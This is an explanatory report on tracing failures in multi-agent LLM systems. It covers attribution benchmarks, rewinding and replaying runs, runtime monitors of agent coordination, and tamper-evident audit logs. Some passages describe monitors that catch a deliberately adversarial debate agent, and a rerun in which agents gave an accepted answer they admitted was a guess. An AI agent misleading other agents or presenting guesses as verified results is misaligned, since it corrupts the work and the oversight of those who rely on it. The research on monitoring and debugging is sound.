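Wang and colleagues give an example from Magentic-One, in which the agents had to find the missing character in a program in the language Unlambda. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9 without checking them. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution from the incomplete definitions, and the system answered "k" instead of a backtick. DCFA attributes the failure to step 12 because it estimates that correcting either earlier step would help but not fully solve the problem. A developer might still want to start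 with the web agent, since complete definitions would help with other Unlambda questions too.

### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three experts examined 289 runs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Each expert independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the failing steps in up to about 60% of cases.

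Many disagreements between experts come from different ideas of a good strategy. If an agent writes code to answer a question that a web search could have settled, one expert may call that the mistake, while another may accept the code and blame a later step. Both can be right about what they would have done, and reading the log can't settle which step was the mistake.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement for TraceElephant with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. In the first round, their three annotators reached 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. The annotators later discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, so the final labels are unanimous partly because of that discussion.

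In and colleagues attribute the low scores of language models to the benchmarks. They report that when models are asked several times, they find a range of plausible causes that match the experts' reasoning well. A benchmark that accepts only one answer counts most of these as wrong.

That explanation is probably incomplete. If every run had seven equally defensible steps and the benchmark's label named one of them at random, a perfect analyst who also picked one of the seven would match the label about 14% of the time, which is the best score for steps in the original Who&When study. Few runs can have seven equally good answers, especially since many runs contain fewer than ten steps. Accepting several answers and asking a model several times also makes a test easier, regardless of what the model understands.

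To handle disagreement among experts, MP-Bench ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. A developer can start with the steps that all three experts marked and treat the rest as possible improvements. The ranking is less helpful to an auditor who has to decide which of two companies' agents is at fault when one expert blames the first company's agent and two blame the second's.

### One agent at a time

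A literature search in October 2026 found no test of failure attribution on agents that work concurrently or call one another freely. All the benchmarks and methods described here number the steps in a single sequence, with exactly one agent acting at each step. Chen and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and In and colleagues state this assumption. The accuracy figures therefore can't be applied to freely connected systems.

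The closest evidence comes from Captain-Agent, a system that assembles its team during the run. In TraceElephant, the best method that only reads the trace scored 67.1% for finding the agent and 30.6% for finding the step on Captain-Agent, compared with 67.0% and 30.8% on Magentic-One, whose team is fixed. This suggests that an unpredictable list of participants may not by itself make failures much harder to trace, as long as the agents take turns and the record includes everything they read.

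Concurrency creates a different problem, because the definition of a decisive error depends on which mistake came first. Suppose the planner asks two researchers for the same figure at the same time, and the writer is told to investigate if their answers differ. Both researchers make the same mistake, so the writer notices nothing. Correcting either mistake would have made the answers differ, and the writer's investigation would have saved the report. Both mistakes are therefore decisive, but neither happened before the other in Lamport's sense. Someone who relied on the order of a numbered log would blame whichever researcher appeared first in it.

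The definition could be adapted to the execution graph by replacing the earliest decisive mistake with every decisive mistake that no other decisive mistake preceded in causal order. In the example, both researchers' mistakes would qualify. A benchmark would then need to accept sets of answers, and an annotator would need a trace that records causes as well as times.

Methods that rely on the order of the log would also have to change. ASCon links each step only to the ones immediately before and after it. Jiang and colleagues tried links that a language model inferred from the content, but found no consistent benefit. Consecutive steps often belong together when agents take turns, but they may be unrelated when ten agents work at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DCFA may become less reliable when interactions branch heavily.

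Some concurrent failures contain no mistaken step. If a writer agent opens a shared notebook a second before a researcher agent saves the final figures, both may have followed their instructions correctly. Fixing this means changing the code that starts the agents so that the writer waits. A deadlock may also contain no mistaken step, and its trace just ends. A method that must return one agent and one step will still return a pair in these cases, and the agent may well be the last one that did any work.

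## Can a cause be confirmed by changing a run and repeating it?

Developers can test a suspected cause by going back to the suspected step, changing it and letting the agents continue. If changed runs succeed clearly more often than unchanged ones, the change made the difference. A single success proves little, because agents can take a different path each time even when nothing has changed.

In the report example, the researcher reads the wrong row of a table and sends the writer costs for the wrong year. If the software saved every agent's state before each message, a developer who suspects this message can restore the state from just before it, correct the costs and let the system continue. By definition, whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, and this procedure tries out that correction.

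A developer can change things other than a message. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five options: have the same model take the step again, dictate its action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation so far, or switch to another model from that step on. Replacing the table would test whether the data was at fault, and switching the model would test whether another model finds the right row.

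### Rewinding by hand

Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. The developers read logs of 50 to more than 100 messages and had to restart the whole run to test a change. If the error came late in the run, they waited a long time to see it, and sometimes it didn't recur.

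The researchers then built AGDebugger, which saves a checkpoint of each agent's state before an agent processes a new message. A user can pause the agents, step through their messages one at a time, or go back to any earlier message and retry or edit it. Each reset starts a new branch, and the old one stays available for comparison. The tool restores agents only approximately. For a web-browsing agent, it saves the page's address and scroll position, but not the scripts running in the page or the data on the website's server.

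Fourteen people tried AGDebugger on two questions that Magentic-One consistently got wrong. Six looked for the errors, and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes per question reading before they edited anything. The other eight received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, but only two succeeded. The eight still rated the reset-and-edit function 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, though that rating reflects how much they liked it and doesn't measure whether their diagnoses were right.

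Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort a baseball table before reading it. The two participants who succeeded both edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a model may be influenced more by the earlier conversation than by one changed message late in it. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had done anything, and the researchers recommend running the same edit several times.

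### DoVer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues automated the procedure in *DoVer* (2025), a paper for ICLR 2026. They adapted AGDebugger for Magentic-One and wrote similar functions for AG2, which took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. They also had to collect new failures, because nobody can restart a system from the published Who&When logs.

DoVer splits a failed run into attempts, each consisting of a plan and the steps taken under it. For each attempt, a language model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason. A model then writes a small edit to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions. The system restores the state before that step, applies the edit and continues the run. It does this three times for each edit.

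The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, a model judges whether the agents carried out the edit and how many of up to five milestones they reached. The suspicion is partially validated if, in at least two runs, the agents carried out the edit and gained more than 20% of the milestones. It is refuted if, in at least two runs, they carried out the edit without such a gain. Any other result is inconclusive.

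| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus maths problems (AG2) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

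The success rates are the share of edited runs that succeeded, not the share of failures that were repaired. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instructions. In one case, the web agent was instructed to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added the tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the cases that had been inconclusive.

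Ma and colleagues also found that different edits can each repair the same failure. One run contained four attempts to find an entry in NASA's online picture archive. In the first, the agent scrolled through the archive, and in the second, it got stuck in the calendar. Better instructions in either attempt might have prevented the failure. A successful edit therefore shows one place where the failure could have been avoided, but there may be others.

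The model that wrote the edits also received the correct answer to the task, which a developer may not have, and an instruction not to reveal it.

### Why a repeated run comes out differently

Developers can often turn off a model's random choice of tokens by setting the temperature to zero, but according to Shah, some of the newest models don't accept the setting, and the output of hosted models varies even at zero. It varies because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a very slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A model service processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one is chosen.

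One different token can change the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes 60,000 agent runs. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

The conditions outside the agents can also change between runs. A provider may update a model, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. Websites change or refuse requests. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which Wikipedia answered normally the first time and returned an error for too many requests on the repeat. According to *Chronicle* (2026), retries and routing decisions also change how many times a step runs.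 When agents work at the same time, a message delayed by a second can reach an agent after it has acted.

Some actions can't be repeated safely. If the planner emailed the report to a customer, restoring the planner's state doesn't unsend the email, and rerunning from an earlier point may send a second one. Developers can replace the real mailbox with a simulated one, but then they are testing a slightly different system.

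### Playing back and generating anew

Two different procedures are called replay. In the first, playback, the software returns the stored output of each model and tool instead of calling them again. This reproduces the old run, costs almost nothing and sends no emails. But it can't test an edit, because there are no stored outputs for new requests. If the corrected researcher agent searches for a different table, for example, the software has to run a real search.

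Testing an edit therefore takes both replay and live execution. SymTrace, a system built by Luan and colleagues, replays stored results up to a chosen step, applies the edit and then calls the models and tools live. During replay, it compares every request with the stored one and stops at the first mismatch.

SymTrace was tested on 536 failed runs from AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, using one model at temperature zero. Complete reruns reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the steps before the failure and running live from there raised this to 81%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps, as in most cases, and about 26 when it could reuse nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check found some errors in its judgments.

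Successful runs were also unstable. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once. A developer who repairs a fault and then sees a previously successful run fail can't conclude from that one failure that the repair broke something.

Before continuing a restored run, a developer also has to decide how closely its state must match the original. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of reconstructing failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. One appeared much better under a strict comparison of text, but most of the difference disappeared when the comparison covered the final database and the task checker's result. A mismatch in printed text therefore doesn't always mean that the restoration failed. A later step may also depend on something that nobody compared, so matching text doesn't guarantee that the restoration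 worked.

### Eight successes in ten

Suppose the developer reruns the failed report many times from the saved point without changing anything, and 30% of the runs produce a correct report. The developer then corrects the researcher's message and runs the system once, and the report is correct. A useless edit would have produced the same result 30% of the time. A developer who tries five useless edits, once each, has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success.

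Ten runs with the same edit are much more informative. If the edit makes no difference and the runs are independent, the probability of k successes is C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. Adding the terms for 8, 9 and 10 gives about a 0.16% chance of eight or more successes, so that result would be strong evidence that the edit helped. Five or more successes would be weak evidence, since that happens by chance about 15% of the time.

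This assumes that the developer knows the 30% success rate. If that rate is an estimate from three successes in ten unchanged runs, it is uncertain too, which makes the evidence weaker. If the edit made no difference, the ten edited runs would still get at least 8 of the 11 total successes by chance about 3.5% of the time.

DoVer's rule of at least two successes in three runs would validate a useless edit 22% of the time if unchanged runs succeeded 30% of the time. Ma and colleagues did not compare DoVer with unedited runs resumed from the same steps. They compared it with two other repair methods, neither of which repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. Chance successes are probably the biggest problem on the maths tasks, where the system failed only 214 of 2,400 on the first try and a second try might have fixed some of those failures without an edit. The system failed 26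 of 28 AssistantBench tasks, so chance successes are less likely there.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds the missing control. It restores the state before a chosen step, then continues the run five times with a new action and five times with the original one, the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The study kept only failures in which the placebo succeeded at most 20% of the time, and on average it succeeded 3.5% of the time. Of the 13 models tested at choosing a step and a new action, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. This is good evidence that a well-chosen change of action can rescue a run. But the runs came from single agents in a simulated back office, where the software could restore every state exactly.

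### What a successful edit proves

Even a reliable improvement doesn't prove that the changed step was a mistake, because an edit can also improve the run by adding the correct costs to a harmless earlier message. Canale and Soulis limit one version of this problem by deleting free-text explanations from the new action, so that nobody can use them to give the agent a plan.

The final answer can also be right for the wrong reason. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, the agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but the web pages they read didn't contain the data. In a complete rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but admitted that they were relying on general historical patterns. The checker counted the rerun as a success even though the agents still couldn't get the data.

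Retaking a step without editing it is also hard to interpret, because all the later steps run again. If the planner repeats its harmless first request, the researcher gets another chance to read the right row, so the planner's step may appear to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a retake still clearly improves the outcome. In the report example, that would be the checker's step if a second check sometimes catches the wrong figure. The rule would then select the same step as TraceElephant's label and a different one from Who&When's. Shah tested the rule only on small artificial models with known causes.

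An edit that doesn't fix the run is ambiguous too, because a second mistake may still spoil the report. DoVer's milestones help because they can show progress in a run that still fails.

### The cost of repeating

The runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used about 426,000 tokens each. At that length, comparing ten edited runs with ten unchanged ones takes 8.5 million tokens. If each run involves ten agents that each use 426,000 tokens, the comparison takes 85 million, and testing five suspected steps takes 426 million. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, investigating one failure would cost about $850. Resuming from a late step costs less because the software plays back the earlier steps instead of generating them again.

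Small improvements take many more runs to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 90 runs with the change and 90 without it.

Choosing the right steps to change and rerun saves money. Luan and colleagues found that edits at steps with visible symptoms, such as repeated actions, repaired 20% of the failures, compared with 4% for edits at random steps, although the edits at steps with symptoms also came with advice based on the symptom. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) predicts from the trace alone which events are worth replaying. On unfamiliar kinds of traces, its top five suggestions included 93% of the events that a fixed replay test would have marked as important. The paper leaves replay with random outcomes to future work. Rerunning also may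 not improve the diagnosis much. In TraceElephant, it raised step-level accuracy by only three percentage points.

### When the edit changes who gets called

None of these experiments tested agents that call one another freely and work at the same time. Ma and colleagues exclude logs from asynchronous agents, and the AGDebugger study used a team with an orchestrator.

In a free topology, one edit can change the rest of the execution graph. Suppose the developer tells the researcher to check the year in the table's heading. In one run, the researcher finds the heading unclear and starts a new agent to look for the company's accounts. In another, it asks the checker, which then calls the writer. The original step 4, in which the checker approved the draft, may have no counterpart in either run. The developer can still compare the final reports or check whether the right figure reached the draft,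 but can't compare the runs step by step.

The run may also have succeeded because the work took a new route. If the researcher's new agent writes the costs section itself, the report may improve because the work bypassed a careless writer, and the wrong figure may matter less than it seems. A developer could repeat the test with code that enforces the original sequence of recipients. If the edit still helps, the corrected content probably matters. But this only works while the original sequence makes sense, and it tests a more restricted system than the one that failed.

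Saving the state is also harder when several agents are active. AGDebugger can take checkpoints between messages because every message passes through one central queue. Without such a queue, the software might save the planner's state just after it sends a request and the researcher's state just before the request arrives. Unless the software also saves the request in transit, the request is lost when the developer restores the run, and the researcher waits for a message that the planner has already sent. Chandy and Lamport published a method for taking consistent snapshots of such systems in 1985, but it works only if every channel between the agents supports it, and a shared website or mailbox usually doesn't.

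## Can failures of coordination be caught while the system is running?

Software can detect some coordination failures during a run from the pattern of messages alone, including stalled agents, lost messages and answers submitted too early, so developers don't have to reconstruct these failures afterwards. But the pattern doesn't reveal false messages that agents handle normally, and it may not reveal agents that stay busy without making progress. The main evidence that this kind of detection works for agents without fixed roles comes from one study with small, artificial tasks.

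In *DIG to Heal*, Yang and colleagues build the execution graph while the agents work, and they check it for signs of trouble. They call this graph the Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG).

### How the graph grows

Each agent has a buffer of events it has received but not yet handled. An idle agent becomes active when its buffer changes. The software then adds an activation node for the agent's turn and an event node for each message or other event the agent produces during that turn.

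The agent must choose an action for each event it handles, and the software labels the arrow from that event as consumed, delayed, rerouted or discarded. An agent that consumes an event must produce a new event or use a tool. A delayed event stays in the buffer, and a rerouted one goes to another agent.

Suppose the researcher sends the writer a table of costs and a duplicate of an old note. The writer drafts a section from the table and discards the note. The writer's activation then has two incoming arrows, labelled "consumed" and "discarded", and an outgoing arrow to the draft.

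The graph also roughly shows how much work is left. Yang and colleagues treat an activation as splitting a problem into subproblems if it produces more events than it takes in, and as reducing the problem otherwise.

### Seven rules and their repairs

Whenever an agent produces an event, the software holds it back and checks the graph against seven rules. If a rule fires, the software can add information to the event, send it to a different agent or create a new event.

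| Pattern | When the rule fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early submission | An agent submits the final answer while other work is unresolved | Return the answer to that agent with a note on the unresolved work |
| Missing termination | No work remains, but no agent submits an answer within a time limit | Add a note that all the work is done |
| Orphaned event | An event has no recipient for longer than a time limit | Return it to the agent that produced it, with a note on its status |
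| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent becomes active within a time limit | Send a new event to all agents |
| Excessive rerouting | Agents keep forwarding an event and none consumes it | Add a note about the repeated forwarding |
| Mixed origins | An agent receives events that don't stem from a common subdivision of the task | Add each event's ancestry |
| Repeated work | Two activations consume the same event, and both count as reducing the problem | Add a note on which part of the result may be a repeat |

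For example, the planner might submit the report while the researcher's costs are still in the writer's buffer. No path of arrows leads from the costs to the report, so the first rule fires and the planner gets the report back. The rule wouldn't help if the planner had never asked for the costs, because the graph would then contain no event about them.

The repairs mostly give agents information, which the agents can ignore. The repairs also create more calls, so the system still needs a hard limit on their number.

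Several rules depend on what Yang and colleagues call a "reasonable" time or number of times, which a developer has to choose. A one-minute limit may flag a two-minute web search as a deadlock, while a ten-minute limit leaves every real deadlock undetected for ten minutes. The deadlock rule also needs an ordinary clock, because agents that have all stopped produce no new events to trigger a check.

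A wait-for graph can find some deadlocks without a time limit. The software draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent or person it is waiting for. If the writer is waiting for the checker's approval and the checker is waiting for the writer's complete draft, the arrows form a cycle. Unlike the execution graph, a wait-for graph can contain cycles because it shows who is waiting now. The personal blog post *the multi agent deadlock that hangs on two calendars* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends this method, which operating systems have long used, and suggests that small systems use a table of who is waiting, for what, and since when.

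The software has to track which agent each one is waiting for, which is difficult if the requirement to wait appears only in the agent's instructions. A cycle of waiting agents proves a deadlock only if each agent needs a reply from the particular agent it is waiting for. If the planner could also approve the outline, for example, the writer might still continue. Developers also need time limits, because an agent waiting for a lost message may not be part of any cycle.

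### What the repairs achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the rules on two artificial tasks, one that involves counting and one that imitates a research job. In both, agents use tools to split a task, process a part and merge the results. An agent's capability is the largest part it can process at once. Agents can process the parts of the counting task in any order, but in the research task they have to finish each stage before starting the next.

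The error score compares the size of the submitted work, S, with the size of the whole task, N. It adds the missing share, 1 − min(S, N)/N, to the excess share, max(S − N, 0)/N. For a 4,000-unit task, the error is 0.25 whether agents submit 3,000 units or 5,000.

The table gives the average error and its standard deviation for seven of the ten settings. Yang and colleagues describe ten runs per setting, with and without repairs. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this clear if the repairs had no effect.

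| Task | Error without repairs | Error with repairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 4 equal agents, load 4,000 | 0.083 ± 0.118 | 0.025 ± 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Counting, 4 equal agents, load 8,000 | 0.688 ± 0.084 | 0.588 ± 0.138 | 0.037 |
| Counting, 6 equal agents, load 6,000 | 0.100 ± 0.249 | 0.017 ± 0.050 | 0.271 |
| Counting, 6 equal agents, load 12,000 | 0.850 ± 0.033 | 0.775 ± 0.065 | 0.004 |
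| Counting, 4 unequal agents, load 2,222 | 0.735 ± 0.266 | 0.533 ± 0.357 | 0.038 |
| Counting, 6 unequal agents, load 222,222 | 0.847 ± 0.279 | 0.568 ± 0.372 | 0.061 |
| Staged, 4 equal agents, 4,000 per stage | 0.50 ± 0.30 | 0.28 ± 0.28 | 0.066 |

The first row looks like a 70% reduction in error, but it probably comes down to two or three runs. Its averages and standard deviations are exactly what one would get if three of nine runs without repairs had an error of 0.25, compared with one of ten runs with repairs, and all the others were perfect. (The unrepaired runs in this setting averaged 2.11 detected failures, which is impossible with ten runs but fits nine.)

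Only three of the ten settings have a p-value below 0.05, and one would pass a strict correction for testing ten settings. But the average error fell in nine of the ten, which would happen only about 1% of the time if it were equally likely to rise or fall in each setting. The repairs therefore probably help, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

When equal agents faced a heavy load, the repairs removed little of the error, about 15% at a load of 8,000 and 9% at 12,000. Each agent can process parts of up to 1,000 units, so four agents can handle a load of 4,000 with one part each, but a load of 8,000 needs at least eight parts. Even with repairs, the submitted work at that load was too small or too large by more than half a task on average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are better at exposing failures than at resolving them.

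At the load of 8,000, the repairs also raised the average running time from 14.3 to 20.1 seconds and the number of detected failures from 2.6 to 9.1. The software sends back early submissions, so the run continues and has more chances to go wrong. The additional failures therefore don't necessarily mean that the agents coordinated worse.

Yang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but one setting suggests that many alarms don't matter to the final result. Four agents with capabilities of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 had a load of 1,111, and every run without repairs ended with an error of zero. The rules still detected an average of 1.8 failures per run.

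The largest test had 20 agents and a load of 100,000. The agents produced no answer within 120 seconds without repairs, but with repairs they produced a valid one within 70 seconds, using 92 calls. The rules detected 16 problems along the way, including eight cases of repeated work and four early submissions. This is the most encouraging result for large groups, but it is a single case. Running times varied a lot even with four agents, so luck may explain part of the difference.

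The tasks also make coordination unusually easy to measure, because software can check how agents split, process and merge a number of units, whereas a real report has no agreed size. The score could also miss some errors. If S is just the total size of the submitted parts, a team that leaves out one part and counts another of the same size twice gets a perfect score.

### What the graph leaves out

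In the report example, the researcher's wrong figure reaches the final report even though every agent consumes the event it receives and passes on a result. None of the seven rules fires, because the graph looks the same as it would with the right figure.

The labels depend on what agents report about themselves. A checker can label a warning as consumed and reply without taking it into account. Agents in ordinary products also don't usually declare an action for every message, so developers would have to require this or infer the labels, which could introduce mistakes.

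Such gaps can exist even though Yang and colleagues prove that every diagnosis that depends only on observable interactions is a function of the graph. They define this dependence to mean that the diagnosis gives the same answer for any two runs with the same graph, so the theorem follows directly from the definition. The function's value for a graph is the diagnosis of any run that produces it, since all such runs have the same diagnosis.

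The same argument would work for something much cruder than a graph, such as the number of messages. If "observable" meant that a diagnosis gives the same answer for any two runs with the same number of messages, one could prove that this number is enough for every observable diagnosis, even though it isn't enough to find a deadlock. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the graph contains the information a developer needs, or how to find a fault in it.

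Two graphs count as the same here if their nodes, arrows and labels match, even if the messages differ. A run with the right costs can therefore have the same graph as a run with the wrong costs, and a monitor that uses only the graph can't distinguish them. To catch the error, it has to read the messages or check the result.

### Detecting a repeated state

The rules can also miss a livelock, such as when the writer and the checker keep revising an introduction, because each message is new and its recipient consumes it at once. Each turn takes in one event and produces one, so the turn counts as reducing the problem by Yang and colleagues' definition.

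A monitor can often find such a livelock by comparing the drafts:

| Round | Checker's message | Writer's next draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The introduction is too long." | Draft A, without the background |
| 2 | "Readers need more context." | Draft B, with the background |
| 3 | "Please tighten the opening." | Draft A again |
| 4 | "It isn't clear why this matters." | Draft B again |

All four messages are different, so a monitor that looks for repeated messages finds nothing. A monitor that stores a fingerprint of each draft finds the first repeat in round 3. It has to compare each draft with all the earlier ones, because consecutive drafts always differ. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints of a thousand drafts take up only about 32 kilobytes.

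It is hard to decide what belongs in the state. A state that includes the whole conversation never repeats, because the conversation keeps growing. If the state includes only the draft, changing one comma hides the repeat. The monitor can instead treat very similar drafts as repeats, but then it may flag a useful correction, such as one changed digit in the total. For a report, it may work better to record which sections the draft contains and which of the checker's complaints are still open.

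If an ordinary program's next step depends only on its current state, a repeated state proves that it will loop forever. But agents remember the conversation and usually choose their words partly at random, so a repeated draft is evidence of a livelock but doesn't prove one, since the writer might find a better compromise the third time. A monitor could first tell both agents that they have returned to an earlier draft and, if it happens again, ask the planner or a person to choose a version.

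In a freely connected system, two agents may be stuck while others make progress. If the researcher adds a new source every minute, the state of the whole system never repeats, so the monitor should compare versions of each document or task separately. It will still miss agents that keep adding useless text to a shared notebook, because the notebook never returns to an earlier state.

Developers often stop agent loops after a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, points out that this cap applies whether or not the answer is still improving, so it wastes tokens on easy tasks and cuts off hard ones. Detecting repeated states can end some unproductive exchanges earlier, but the cap is still needed to stop the ones it misses.

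### Monitors that read the content

Some monitors also examine what agents write. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ordinary code checks each step and calls a supervisor agent only when it finds an error, a sign of inefficiency or a tool result longer than 3,000 characters. The supervisor can approve the step, give advice, replace the tool result with a corrected or shorter version, or have another agent check the facts.

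On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the supervisor cut token use by 29.7%, from about 528,000 to 371,000 per task. Accuracy stayed at 50.9%. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own tokens, which made up 15.5% of the total. Supervision added less than 90 seconds per task.

Much of the saving came from shortening long tool results rather than from better coordination. Without this shortening, the saving fell to 16.0%. Without the advice for inefficient agents, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, or about four questions, a drop that could be due to chance.

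On GAIA, the code's loop rule fires only if an agent's last five tool calls are identical, so an agent that alternates between two searches doesn't trigger it. The code also calls the supervisor every eight steps, which gives it another chance to notice the loop. Repetition is sometimes useful, as when an agent scrolls through a long document, so the supervisor can let the agent continue. Lin and colleagues measure success mainly by token use and accuracy, which doesn't show how often the supervisor interrupted useful work. Their main test used a system in which a manager delegates to other agents, so it provides little evidence about systems whose agents call one another freely.

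In *GUARDIAN*, by contrast, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025) try to identify which agent is spreading an error. They tested groups of three to seven agents that answer a question in rounds and read each other's answers. After each round, a small neural network reconstructs the pattern of answers and links between agents. The system removes the agent whose answers and links the network reconstructs least accurately, and the others continue.

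In one test of GUARDIAN, Zhou and colleagues made one of four GPT-4o agents argue for wrong answers to maths problems. The agents got 45.2% of the problems right with ordinary debate and 72.1% with GUARDIAN. The best alternative, an earlier method called DyLAN that chooses which agents take part, reached 70.3%, so GUARDIAN's advantage over it was small.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the agent GUARDIAN removed was at fault in 67% to 95% of cases, depending on the task and the type of error. This measure gives more weight to early rounds. By the same measure, up to a third of removals were of an agent that had done nothing wrong. This risk is probably greatest when most agents share a mistake, because the one agent with the right answer then looks unusual. The results don't show how often GUARDIAN would remove agents from a debate in which nobody was wrong.

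Removing agents saves money because the removed agents no longer answer. On general-knowledge questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 4.5 model requests instead of 8, although this count doesn't include the cost of running the detection network.

### When an alarm does harm

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose one run in a hundred ends in a livelock, and a monitor detects 95% of the livelocks but raises an alarm in 5% of the healthy runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches 9 or 10 livelocks and raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly 84% of its alarms are false. This may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a note to a message, but if it stops the run or removes an agent, the monitor could do more damage than the livelocks.

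*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* uses a mathematical model to show that corrections that are too strong or too late can make a group's beliefs swing back and forth. For example, suppose an estimate is 1 too high for three steps, and a checker then repeatedly subtracts the error it saw two steps earlier. The error goes 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep growing. If the checker subtracts less than about 62% of the old error each time, the swings die out. The model also predicts that checking answers against facts stabilizes beliefs. Real agents don't adjust their beliefs by a fixed formula, so they may not behave this way.

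The DIG avoids part of this problem by holding back each event until the software has checked it. This is practical because its rules examine only the graph, whereas monitors that interpret an agent's reasoning can take much longer. *EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's reasoning with records of past failures, which takes about five seconds. In preliminary tests on three systems, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures it finds, was 74% to 86%. If both shares were 80%, the method would miss one failure in five, and one in five of its alarms would be false.

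If a system held back every message for such a check, a chain of 100 calls would take over eight minutes longer. If it delivered messages immediately, other agents could act on a mistake before the check flagged it. EAGER also depends on past failures recurring and is designed for systems with stable chains of calls, so it would probably work less well when agents choose new routes in every run.

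## What can an outside auditor establish, and who can be held responsible?

An outside auditor can establish much of what a group of agents did if software outside the agents' control recorded it. Establishing who was responsible is harder, because that depends on permissions and human decisions that may not appear in the agents' messages.

The auditor has to show that the record is complete and unaltered, that each action was taken by an identified agent, and that each agent's authority can be traced to a person or an organisation. The auditor can't take any of this on trust, because the people who keep the record may be the ones at fault.

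### What a hash chain proves

A hash function produces a text's fingerprint, the same sort of short code that developers can use to match files. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, software computes each log entry's code from the entry and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the text of entry i. Here is a short log with invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer):

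| Entry | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner asks researcher for costs | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Researcher sends writer "$2.1 million" | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3. Writer sends draft to checker | 9c07 | b52e |
| 4. Checker approves draft | b52e | d84e |

Suppose somebody changes the figure in entry 2 to $2.4 million after a complaint. The code for entry 2 changes too, and no longer matches the copy stored with entry 3. The forger can recompute the codes for entries 2, 3 and 4 so that they match again, but the last code will then no longer be d84e. An auditor who received d84e when the run ended can see that the log was changed. If nobody outside the company has a copy of the last code, the chain gives little protection against forgery by whoever keeps the log.

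The chain doesn't prove that the software recorded everything. If the researcher also sent the figure to a customer and no software logged that message, the four entries would still fit together. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the software only numbers what it records. The chain also preserves any entry that was false when it was written.

An auditor can find omissions in a log only by comparing it with records that somebody else keeps. If the log contains 409 model requests and the model's provider billed for 412, three are missing. A recipient's log can also show a message that is missing from the sender's. The comparison fails if both sides left out the same event, or if the agents used a channel that neither side recorded.

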